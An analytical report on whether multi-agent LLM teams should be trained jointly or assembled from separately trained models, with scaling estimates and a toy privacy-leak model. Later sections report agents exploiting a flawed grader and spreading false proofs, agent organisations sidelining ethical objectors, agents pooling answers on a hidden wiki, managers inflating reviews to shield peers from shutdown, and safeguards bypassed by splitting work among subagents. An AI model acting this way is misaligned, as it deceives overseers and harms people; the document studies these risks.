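| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | Moonshot's | The orchestrator's | Delegation learned | Technical report with the reward formula |
| OpenAI's multi-agent episodes | OpenAI's | Undisclosed | Learned at least in part | Company statements and interviews |
| Avalon-M1 | General Reasoning's | The one set that all agents share | Hierarchy written, teamwork learned | Research paper without an equal-budget solo comparison |
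| M-GRPO | Two copies of an open Qwen3 model | Both agents' | Roles written, delegation learned | Research paper that shows the gaps only as curves |
| The 36 small workflows | Open Qwen3 models | Every role's | Workflow written, behaviour in each role learned | Research paper with solo-trained controls |
| The swarms of Jha and colleagues | Copies of open Qwen3 models | The one set that all agents share | Learned, with general advice in the prompt | Research paper with solo-trained controls |

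In every case where the documents establish that a team's result was used to update weights, one organisation held the weights of all the agents. Most of these teams are also copies of one model, which makes joint training a fairly small addition to the reinforcement learning a developer already does. The developer adds episodes in which several copies work on the same task, scores the result, and includes every copy's actions in the same update.

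Jha and colleagues show that training a team requires little change. They use GRPO with a whole team's attempt in place of a single answer, and they weight teams equally whatever their size. The result is still a single model, which can also work alone. A developer in this position has to decide how many team episodes to include and how large the teams should be, but doesn't have to choose between two ways of building a team.

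A company that combines several closed models can't compute their gradients, so it has to assemble its team from separately trained models. Open models are an exception, since anyone with enough processors can train two of them together, whoever made them. Moonshot also supports assembled teams. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.6 came with Claw Groups, a research preview in which agents from different vendors coordinate.

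One product can mix both approaches. For example, OpenAI could train a model to work with copies of itself, and Cursor could then use it as a worker under an Anthropic planner. The worker would have had multi-agent training, but the team would not have been trained together. Habits such as reporting clearly would probably carry over, but others might not, because every partner in training wrote the way the worker does. Jha and colleagues gave their agents random names to keep them from learning conventions tied to one teammate, but all the teammates were still copies of the same model.

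### What extra agents buy

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, includes results for teams of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, performance improved most between one and ten agents and much less beyond ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, so adding agents beyond ten mostly made the work faster.

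Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has estimated how efficiently teams buy it. He borrows a parameter from economics, λ, which measures how well a task divides among workers. N workers together make N^λ times the progress of one. If λ is 1, ten agents work ten times as fast as one, and if λ is 0, they work no faster. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Ten agents then yield between

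10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 and 10^0.7 ≈ 5.0

times one agent's progress. They finish a fixed job sooner but use 2.0 to 3.2 times as many agent-hours. Anthropic's ten-agent Opus 5 team, which was 5.9 times as fast as a lone agent, would have a λ of about 0.77, though Anthropic measured speed in its own way.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what better teamwork is worth. Suppose joint training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7.

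| Agents | Progress at λ = 0.5 | Progress at λ = 0.7 | Gain from the higher λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 6.3 times |

A developer whose customers run three agents would gain about 25 per cent, which better prompts might also achieve. A developer that itself runs thousands would gain far more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of research progress should account for how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once. Joint training could be one such technology, although nobody has measured its effect on λ.

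Ord's range can also be used to estimate how long one agent would have needed for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If the range held for 10,000 agents, their 88 hours would correspond to about one year of work by one agent at λ = 0.5 and about six years at λ = 0.7. A team of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days. The range might not apply, however, because OpenAI used a different, unreleased model and λ may well fall as teams grow.

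### Teams against individuals with ample resources

The Microsoft and Berkeley paper of 17 September 2026 challenges the idea that teams are only faster, and that one agent with enough time should eventually match them. The description in Understanding AI fits *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), in which identical agents exchange evidence through a shared workspace, with no assigned roles and no orchestrator.

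On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, a team of three agents matched 13 independent agents in the number of games solved, and a team of five matched 33. The teams also solved a game that no single agent solved in any trial. If each independent agent had a 10 per cent chance of solving a game, increasing their number from three to 13 would raise the chance that at least one solves it from 27 to 75 per cent.

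A team of three can be worth 13 agents even when λ is below 1, because the two comparisons use different baselines. λ measures a team against one agent that keeps building on its own work. The 13 agents can't build on each other's work, so most of them repeat the same early discoveries. The gains from communication came only after an initial coordination overhead, and the paper leaves open whether they would appear when feedback is sparse, noisy or subjective.

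Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that communication has limits too. They gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B a shared forum and 12 hours for each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up processor code and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks where they also ran one team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent.

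Their explanation uses the mean score of a team of size k, μₖ, and its standard deviation, σₖ. If scores are roughly normal, the expected best result from a budget of B agents is about

V = μₖ + σₖ · √(2 ln(B/k))

One big team gets only the first term because it produces only one attempt. Independent agents give the most attempts to choose from, but their mean score is low. On a graph node classification task, one agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The team and the ten independent agents ran for the same time, so the team's extra 9.9 points came from sharing. A lone agent's mean rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve.

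The formula also shows how joint training could raise the average score but lower the best of several. On the graph task, teams of ten had a mean score of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The exact multiplier for ten normal samples is 1.54, so the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. If training raised the mean by five points but halved the spread, a single team would average 84.0, but the expected best of ten would fall to 90.5. A developer whose customers run many teams and keep the best result would therefore have to preserve variety as well as raise the average.

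Teams show less of an advantage in other comparisons. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used automated search to improve both a single agent and a team, with the same total number of model calls for each. Success rates rose by 9.7 percentage points for the single agent and 11.2 for the team, a difference well within noise. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied the single agent. In *SwarmBench*, a single agent also improved on most of the four tasks tested when given the swarm's budget, so part of a swarm's usual lead comes from its larger budget.

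With a frontier model, whether a team beats a lone agent depends on the job. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a lone Opus 5.5 agent with a $300 budget made a piece of processor code 1.65 times as fast, while a team with the same budget made it 2.13 times as fast. On a second job, the two had similar results after spending $200 each. The lone agent spent only that much in the 20 hours available, while the team spent $509 and kept improving. A team can spend money faster than one agent, which matters when the deadline is fixed.

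Teams don't always save time, however. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol teams beat a lone agent on ProgramBench, but teams whose lead waited for its workers took at least 3.5 times as long. Large teams can also need many tokens before they outperform isolated agents. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics project, swarms of 18 and 48 agents eventually did better than two isolated agents but did worse at the same token count. Swarms of five did at least as well as the isolated agents at that count.

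These results suggest that teams help most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. Understanding AI summarises the Microsoft and Berkeley paper the same way. None of the results compares jointly trained teams with teams of separately trained models. They show that finished models sharing a plain forum already get a good part of the benefit, so joint training should be compared with that setup rather than with a single agent.

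### The distance between products and experiments

The experiments that compare trained and untrained teams are much smaller than the products. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to 4 May 2026, contrasts academic tests with Kimi K2.6's 300 subagents and with a project in which sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler. Jha and colleagues trained with only four agents. Zhang warns that the industrial figures are company-reported limits and that nobody has independently verified the training behind them. A limit of 300 subagents in use also doesn't show how many took part in a training episode.

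The survey found no public statement on whether OpenAI or Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train the agents in Codex or Claude Code to coordinate. OpenAI has since partly disclosed this for its frontier models in its August post. Anthropic has still published no such statement about Claude Code.

Published methods are also uneven in what they train. Zhang tagged 84 works by the smallest unit to which each attaches a reward or other training signal. That unit was the agent in 23 works, the role in 10, the orchestrator in 8, the turn in 5 and the message in 2. Only one of the two message-level works explicitly estimates what would have happened without a given message. Zhang also splits orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method explicitly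 for deciding when to stop, although a large team that stops late wastes a lot of compute. Jha and colleagues' later reward penalizes token use, which trains stopping indirectly.

### What favours assembly

Rollout cost is the most predictable obstacle to joint training. If each agent in a team of n writes as much as a lone agent, and a fraction f of episodes use teams, then team episodes take up

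nf / (1 − f + nf)

of all the text generated in training. With teams of ten in a tenth of the episodes, that is 53 per cent. With teams of four it is 31 per cent. A developer therefore has good reason to train with small teams, as OpenAI says it does, and hope that the skills carry over to larger ones. They did so partly for Jha and colleagues, whose number-sharing agents kept a clear advantage over the controls with up to twelve agents but struggled with sixteen.

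Credit assignment adds to this cost because training needs more rollouts when credit is noisy. But Avalon-M1 improved with shared credit and large batches, so for a rich developer the problem is more an expense than a barrier.

Frequent model replacement favours assembly more strongly. Help Net Security reports one early test in which Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, while Opus 5 had needed more than 20. Changing the model made the work more than six times faster in that test, whereas Ord estimates a speed-up of 3.2 to 5.0 times from adding nine agents. A buyer that had trained its worker agents to suit Opus 5 might have hesitated to switch.

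A good harness is easier to keep when models are replaced. *AutoSwarm* (2026) tested one harness with models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and the harness raised their pass rates on long programming tasks by 10.0, 12.5 and 15.0 percentage points, averaged over two runs each. Replacement matters less to a developer that trains copies of its own model, because it can reuse the same multi-agent tasks to train the next version. It matters most for pairs of separate models like M-GRPO's, where replacing one agent discards what the other learned about it.

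General capability also reduces the need for joint training. A model that writes clear instructions, follows them and checks its results will work better in a team even if it was trained alone. The early testers who found Opus 5.5 better at delegating may have seen this effect. But solo training improves only the teamwork skills that also help on solo tasks.

### What favours training together

The clearest example of a skill with no individual benefit comes from an extra test in Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task. They rewarded one set of agents for the team's success and another set for each agent's own success. Agents in both sets could send messages. After training, the team-rewarded agents succeeded 93 per cent of the time and the individually rewarded agents 13 per cent. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so the individually rewarded agents increasingly waited for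 others to share first, and many ended up never sending theirs.

Training on examples of successful teamwork reached only 35 per cent, so imitation could not replace the team reward. In the maze task, however, individual reward worked about as well as team reward, because a teammate's report helps each agent find the exit. The maze agents also needed demonstrations before reinforcement learning gave them an advantage over independent agents. The team reward mattered when helping did not benefit the helper, though this result comes from small models and one training run for each arrangement.

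Delegation is another skill that training might improve. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. Their model was much smaller than a frontier model, and better instructions might have helped, but Moonshot did train its orchestrator to choose how to divide work.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers can't foresee every task, so Epoch AI expects models to learn how many agents to create and how to settle conflicts between them. It compares prompts that fix the agents' roles and numbers to "let's think step by step", a phrase that users added to prompts until training made it unnecessary. It also said that major announcements of training for teamwork within a year or two would be no surprise. Moonshot's came five months later and OpenAI's a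 year later. Epoch AI's prediction that rigid frameworks would fade away has held up less well, since Cursor's much-improved swarm of July 2026 relied heavily on coordination designed by engineers.

The costs of joint training limit how many team episodes a developer with its own model can run and how large the teams can be, but they aren't a strong reason to run none. Such developers will probably include some multi-agent training routinely. The advantages of joint training hardly matter to a company that combines other developers' closed models, because it can't train those models together.

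### Signs of which way developers are moving

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of equally able models trained with and without multi-agent episodes, which OpenAI has not published. A developer that took joint training seriously would almost certainly run this test internally. If the results stay unpublished, a developer could still state in a system card whether the reward goes to the team and which agents' actions produce training updates.

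Outsiders can look at the instructions that come with new models. If later versions of Anthropic's prompting guide drop the advice on multi-agent tasks and teams keep working well, the models have learned to work in teams without it, though general capability could be the reason. If results with 30 or 100 agents improved faster from one model to the next than results with one agent, that would point more specifically to joint training.

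Another test is whether a model works much better with its own copies than with equally capable models from other developers. If it does, and earlier versions did not, that would suggest the developer has begun training copies together, and buyers would have a reason to take whole teams from one provider. Continued success for mixed teams like Cursor's would favour assembling teams from separately trained models.

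Ownership would also stop being the main barrier if commercial terms changed and providers of closed models began to train them on the results of a customer's whole team. An earlier sign would be Cursor training its all-Grok team on the finished software.

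## What gradient-based training can promise for a team's behaviour

A provider that trained its models on the results of a customer's team would improve the team's scores and gain some control over its behaviour. If a team does something harmful, a developer that trains it can update the weights to make that behaviour less likely, while a company that combines closed models has to rely on other remedies. How much this difference matters depends on how well gradient-based training controls behaviour.

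### The optimistic argument

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes the essay's main points but disagrees with much of it. Belrose and Pope call an AI a "white box" because its developers can read and change every weight. Nobody can do this to a human brain, so parents and teachers have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and some children do the opposite to rebel. With an AI, the essay says, "we are the innate reward system", because developers can calculate which changes to the weights would make a wanted behaviour more likely and then make those changes.

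Belrose and Pope add that developers control everything an AI sees and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly. They also argue that training would break up a secret harmful plan, because the parts of the network that maintain the plan could be improving the AI's performance instead. They expect even superhuman AI to stay controllable, since each generation of controllable systems can help control the next.

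One of Byrnes's objections is that the essay's arguments would not apply to an AI that learns very differently from today's language models. Belrose replies in a comment under the post that the arguments hold "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization", which she contrasts with prompt engineering. The teams in question here all consist of language models, so Byrnes's objection does not affect them. Belrose's condition matters for assembled teams, because white-box optimisation may have shaped every member but nobody has applied it to how the members work together.

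Belrose thinks even prompting gives developers more control over AI than anyone has over people, because developers can run many controlled experiments. They keep that advantage with an assembled team, as Cursor showed by comparing its two harnesses.

Policy-gradient training is also only partly a white-box method. The trainer can see every weight, but changes them according to measured scores on the training tasks, with whatever teammates are present. This guarantees nothing about harm that the scores leave out, or about how the agent will behave with teammates it has never met.

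Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's post, agrees that access to the weights is an advantage. He worries most about very capable systems that developers align in a lab and then release into a world where they interact with other AI systems in ways that are hard to monitor. He also worries that training rewards whatever looks good to evaluators, which may not be what they want.

### A harm that neither agent causes alone

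Suppose, in the example of the searcher and the writer, that the searcher's full notes contain a private detail, such as someone's home address. A writer that rechecks the notes removes the detail, while a writer that trusts them publishes it. Short notes leave the detail out, so the harm occurs only when the searcher writes full notes and the writer trusts them, which is also the combination with the highest success rate.

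The separately trained pair, in which the searcher sends short notes and the writer trusts them, succeeds with probability 0.50 and publishes nothing private. The developer then replaces the searcher with a newer model that sends full notes. The probability of success rises to 0.80, which looks like a clear improvement, but the team now publishes private details.

Both models passed their own tests. The searcher never publishes anything, and the writer's test used notes prepared in advance, without private details. The harm doesn't lead to a training update, so the developer has to notice the problem and fix it with a prompt or a filter. If the developer tells the writer to remove private details and the writer complies nine times in ten, a tenth of the answers still contain private details.

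In joint training, the trainer can subtract a penalty from the team's score whenever it finds a private detail in the answer. The table shows the effect of a 0.10 penalty.

| Combination | Success | Score if the trainer detects every leak | Score if it detects 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notes, writer trusts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short notes, writer rechecks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Full notes, writer rechecks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
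| Full notes, writer trusts | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

With full detection, the best policy moves to full notes and rechecking, at 0.75 against 0.70. As before, let p be the probability of full notes and q the probability that the writer trusts them. The derivative for the writer was 0.2p − 0.15, and the penalty changes it to

∂J/∂q = 0.1p − 0.15

This is negative for every possible p, so training pushes the writer towards rechecking regardless of what the searcher does. The team's success falls by 0.05, and the team stops publishing private details.

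When training updates only one agent, the result again depends on which one. If the writer learns while the new searcher stays frozen, the writer starts to recheck, because rechecking raises its score from 0.70 to 0.75. If the searcher learns while a trusting writer stays frozen, the searcher keeps sending full notes, because they score 0.70 and short notes score 0.50. The private details still get out, even though the searcher has reached its highest possible score. Only a penalty above 0.30 would make short notes the better choice, and success would then fall back to 0.50.

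| Arrangement | Resulting habits | Success | Publishes private details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled, after the new searcher arrives | Full notes, trust | 0.80 | Yes |
| Only the writer learns | Full notes, recheck | 0.75 | No |
| Only the searcher learns | Full notes, trust | 0.80 | Yes |
| Both learn, with shared or separate weights | Full notes, recheck | 0.75 | No |

Orchestrator-only training can therefore remove harms that the orchestrator can prevent, for example by checking the subagents' reports or changing their instructions. A swarm like Kimi's stays exposed to its frozen subagents' harmful habits if instructions don't change them and they don't show in the subagents' final messages.

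Shared and separate weights give the same result in the table, but they differ when the developer changes a model. With separate weights, the developer can replace only the writer. If the new writer trusts its notes, the harm returns until the developer trains the pair together again. With shared weights, a new model takes over both roles. The developer still has to repeat the training, but there is no mismatch between two models to overlook.

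### When the trainer misses some of the harm

If the trainer detects a fraction d of the leaks, the harmful pair scores 0.80 − 0.10d on average. This beats the safe pair's 0.75 whenever d is below one half. At 40 per cent detection, the harmful pair scores 0.76 and remains the highest-scoring policy.

The derivative for the writer is then 0.16p − 0.15, which is positive when the searcher sends full notes more than about 94 per cent of the time. If training starts with short notes and a trusting writer, the writer's probability of trusting falls to about 0.70, then slowly climbs back to 1. A team that published nothing private before joint training publishes private details in every answer by the end. Gradient-based training has worked as designed, and the penalty has only delayed this result.

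The developer can favour the safe pair by raising the penalty until the penalty multiplied by the detection rate exceeds 0.05. That requires a penalty above 0.125 at 40 per cent detection and above 0.50 at 10 per cent. But a larger penalty also takes more from the score of safe answers that are wrongly flagged. Suppose the penalty is 0.50 and the detector catches 40 per cent of leaks, but also wrongly flags a quarter of the safe answers written from full notes. The harmful pair then scores 0.60 and the safe pair 0.625. Short notes with rechecking score 0.65 if they never set off an alarm, so training settles on a safe but less useful team.

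No penalty reduces harm that the detector always misses. If the writer sometimes words a private detail in a way the detector doesn't recognise, those answers keep their full score of 0.80, and training makes that wording more common. This is a small example of Marks's worry about rewarding what looks good to evaluators.

Rare harms are hard to train away even with perfect detection, because they hardly appear in the data. The Avalon run began with 3,200 attempts per update. At that rate, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about once every three updates, and its penalty would be one signal among thousands.

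### Organisations of individually trained models

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's good behaviour persists when copies of it form a team. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic. Their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to follow a published constitution. The researchers describe the agents as individually trained, and they assigned roles through prompts without updating any weights, so the teams were assembled rather than jointly trained.

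In ten of the twelve tasks, agents in a consultancy email each other and write a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies. One asks for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that one real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders build software. One program recommends news articles and gets more views if it includes misinformation. The other decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

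The baseline was a single agent running on the same model. In the consultancy tasks, its prompt also included a list of the roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them. There were 15 attempts at each consultancy task and 50 at each software task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
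|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results but behaved less ethically in all three settings. Depending on the setting, the ethics score measures how well a consultancy proposal fits the constitution, how little misinformation the news program recommends, or how few sepsis cases the treatment program misses.

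Another language model graded the consultancy proposals. Single agents refused more often, which earned them perfect ethics scores, but refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the consultancy gap. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the single agent's proposals 0.72 on average and the organisations' 0.38, while the model grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The model's scores may overstate the gap somewhat, but the human raters also found a large one.

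Transcripts show how the organisations came to overlook ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics, while a single agent, which saw the whole problem, always reasoned about it. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and later left those agents off the mailing list. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though its own algorithm was more balanced. Each agent may have been less careful because it had a reviewer or colleague who might catch the problem.

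Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancies were organised. The gap varied by model. GPT-4.1 showed little gap, partly because its single agents also scored low on ethics, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails. The researchers claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings.

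None of the organisations had been trained jointly, so the experiment cannot show whether joint training would close the gap. The effect would depend heavily on the reward. A team reward based only on the business score would favour the organisations' behaviour over the single agent's and probably widen the gap.

### A hundred agents and one flawed grader

Google DeepMind saw bad behaviour spread within a team during an experiment designed to study collaboration, according to Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, with a prompt that forbade cheating. An automatic grader checked their proofs. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages, and a shared library that received every accepted solution.

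In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. Its accepted solutions went into the library, where other agents learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

DeepMind sorted the agents by how they responded. Nine per cent used the flaw readily, and another 5 per cent used it after hesitating. Twenty-four per cent refused and protested by warning other agents, filing bug reports or boycotting the work. The other 62 per cent never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 cheated, or about 37 per cent, so the headline figure of 14 per cent understates how often agents cheated when they had the choice.

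The rules of the experiment encouraged this. Each problem went permanently to the first agent whose solution the grader accepted, so an honest agent could lose a problem it was still working on to one that cheated. Agents that saw false proofs go unpunished concluded that the warning in their prompt was a bluff. The protests achieved little because nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, and agents could not remove a false proof from the library. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

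All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether Google had trained this model to work with others, so the experiment doesn't show how solo training and joint training compare. But cheating spread between agents through what they read in the library and in each other's messages, without any change to the model's weights.

If this had been a training run with the same grader, policy-gradient updates would have made the actions that produced the false proofs more likely, because the team's measured score rose from 37 to 71. A team reward would also have given the 24 agents that protested the same credit as those that cheated.

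### Whether safe members make a safe team

A supporter of assembled teams can reply that developers only need to train safe habits into each model. For example, a writer that removes private details from any notes it receives protects the team whatever the searcher sends. The developer can teach the writer this habit without the searcher, by putting private details into some of the notes in its solo test and penalising it when it publishes them.

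This takes a larger penalty than joint training does, because trusting the notes beats rechecking them by 0.20 in the writer's solo test but by only 0.05 in the team. If half the test notes contain private details and the trainer catches every leak, the penalty has to exceed 0.40 before the writer learns to recheck. In the team, any penalty above 0.05 is enough. Still, a developer can choose a larger penalty, and the habit of rechecking then also protects the writer's future teams.

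Shen and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 support the reply quite well. The newer model nearly closed the ethics gap between the single agent and the organisation in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The gap stayed the same in the news task, which the researchers take as evidence that training a single agent well does not reliably carry over to an organisation. But in that task, the single agent and the organisation both scored 0.213 higher than with Opus 4.1. The researchers estimate that the organisations' ethics scores rose by 0.50, 0.21 and 0.17 in the three settings, so the better-behaved model gave a better-behaved organisation each time. The experiment doesn't show what in Anthropic's training produced the improvement, or whether multi-agent tasks played a part.

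The reply fails when no agent can see the harm. Two facts found by different searchers may each be harmless but identify a person when combined, and an agent that handles only one of them has nothing to object to. In DeepMind's run, good habits could not help the 62 agents that never knew about the flaw. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that got around a model's safeguards by splitting its campaign among subagents, and concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Huang, Jiang and colleagues likewise argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that some failures of groups cannot be reduced to failures of their members.

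Safe habits also have to work in the kind of team the agent joins. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals. A model that handles a subagent's report carefully may therefore do worse when a peer asks it for a favour. Solo training can include simulated peers, but it becomes more like team training as those peers become more realistic.

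### One update for every copy

When all the agents share weights, a developer doesn't have to find out which one needs correcting, because one update changes every copy. This is an advantage for a large team, and it doesn't require joint training. Anthropic, for example, could train a single Claude model on exercises based on a failure of its Research agents, then use the new version in every role.

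But an update that reaches every copy doesn't have the same effect in every situation. DeepMind's agents had identical weights, yet some cheated while others reported the cheating. They differed in their assigned personas and in what each had seen during the run. Likewise, Opus 4.1 reasoned about ethics when one agent had the whole problem, but not when an agent had only the financial projections. A developer that trains a model to be careful as a writer still has to check whether the model is careful as a searcher.

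Copies can also go wrong together. Anderson warns that misalignment that arises from what agents read during a task may be correlated across instances. A large team that shares its discoveries makes this more serious. Suppose each of 100 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the grader and using it. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

In DeepMind's run, one agent's discovery was enough, because other agents with the same abilities could get it from the library. A developer that tested one agent 100 times and saw one bad attempt might consider the model fairly safe, but a team of 100 would more likely than not contain an agent that finds the flaw.

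### Learning from the transcripts of deployed teams

A developer of an assembled team can also record what the team does and train later models on the transcripts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly began building training environments that teach agents to resist persuasive peers. In the example, the developer would find the private detail in a published answer, trace it to the full notes, and add notes like these to the writer's training.

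Old transcripts are limited as training data because they mostly show what the old model did. If the writer rechecked its notes only 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 transcripts contain about ten examples of rechecking, too few to measure its effect well. The developer does better to restart the recorded episode many times just before the writer's decision and let the current model choose each time. Belrose and Pope's point about resetting an AI and repeating the experiment applies here.

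This kind of replay treats the searcher as frozen. The recorded notes don't change when the writer does, so the writer can learn to recheck them, but the searcher can't learn to leave out the private details. If the writer asks the searcher a question, the recording contains no answer. The developer then has to run the searcher live, and if the developer updates both agents on the result, that is joint training.

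Whoever does the training also needs the transcripts. In Cursor's team of Opus planners and Composer workers, Anthropic's servers handle only the planners' side of the conversation, and only Cursor has the complete record. Even a complete record of the official channels may leave out messages that agents exchange elsewhere. Clark describes how, in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used an obscure German wiki to pool answers during a web-search task. Outside researchers later found 18,000 of their posts.

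DeepMind's run gives some support to this reply, because the swarm's official channels left a clear record. The researchers could reconstruct how the cheating spread and who resisted it. According to Clark, they recommend that developers give agents explicit channels that people can audit. The Next Web adds that those channels spread the cheating but also made the protests possible, so removing them would have removed the agents' own audit. But neither account mentions an attempt to train a model on these transcripts, so the benefit for later models is untested here.

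Training on transcripts can improve the next model, but it also comes too late to stop the team that caused the harm. The cheating reached every remaining problem in 27 minutes, and no developer retrains a large model that fast. During the task, the developer can control the team only through the harness. Someone watching the complaints channel could have paused the run or closed the library.

### Whether assembly avoids collusion

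The last reply is that joint training creates its own danger, because a team reward rewards agents for any cooperation that raises the score. At a 40 per cent detection rate, the searcher and the writer get a higher reward by publishing private details together than by working safely. A reviewer who shares the team's reward gains from approving a colleague's false result whenever the grader misses it. OpenAI believes that multi-agent training led to its agents' unauthorised communication, which gives this reply limited support.

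A developer that never uses a team reward avoids this incentive, but its agents may collude anyway. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven leading models and found that an AI manager may inflate its assessment of another agent if a bad review could get that agent shut down. This counts against Belrose and Pope's expectation that each generation of AI can help control the next, since a supervisor that protects the systems it supervises is of little use. Anderson reports that Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Some of these models may have been trained for teamwork, so neither case proves that collusion arises without such training.

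Marks speculated in 2023 that AI systems that deal mostly with other AI systems during training might come to care about each other and not about people. He reasoned that people develop cooperative values partly because they have to deal with many others of similar ability, and that the same process might affect AI systems. If he is right, joint training is more likely to produce such loyalties than deployment in an assembled team, which doesn't update the models' weights. Later training on transcripts from deployed teams could still have the same effect.

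The cheating in DeepMind's swarm had more to do with competition than collusion. Some agents cheated because others were taking the remaining problems. A reward shared by the whole team would have removed that motive, but agents would still have had an incentive to exploit the grader, since false proofs would have raised everyone's score. Individual rewards also create problems. Jha and colleagues found that individually rewarded agents stopped sharing the numbers their teammates needed.

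A developer could train the working agents on the team's result but score the reviewer only on work with known faults, so that it gets no reward for approving a bad result. This removes the reviewer's incentive to collude, but the workers still get more reward when they get a faulty result past it. If the reviewer stays frozen, its blind spots don't change, and the workers have thousands of rollouts in which to find them. The developer therefore has to keep testing the reviewer on the workers' latest output and retrain or replace it when it starts to miss faults.
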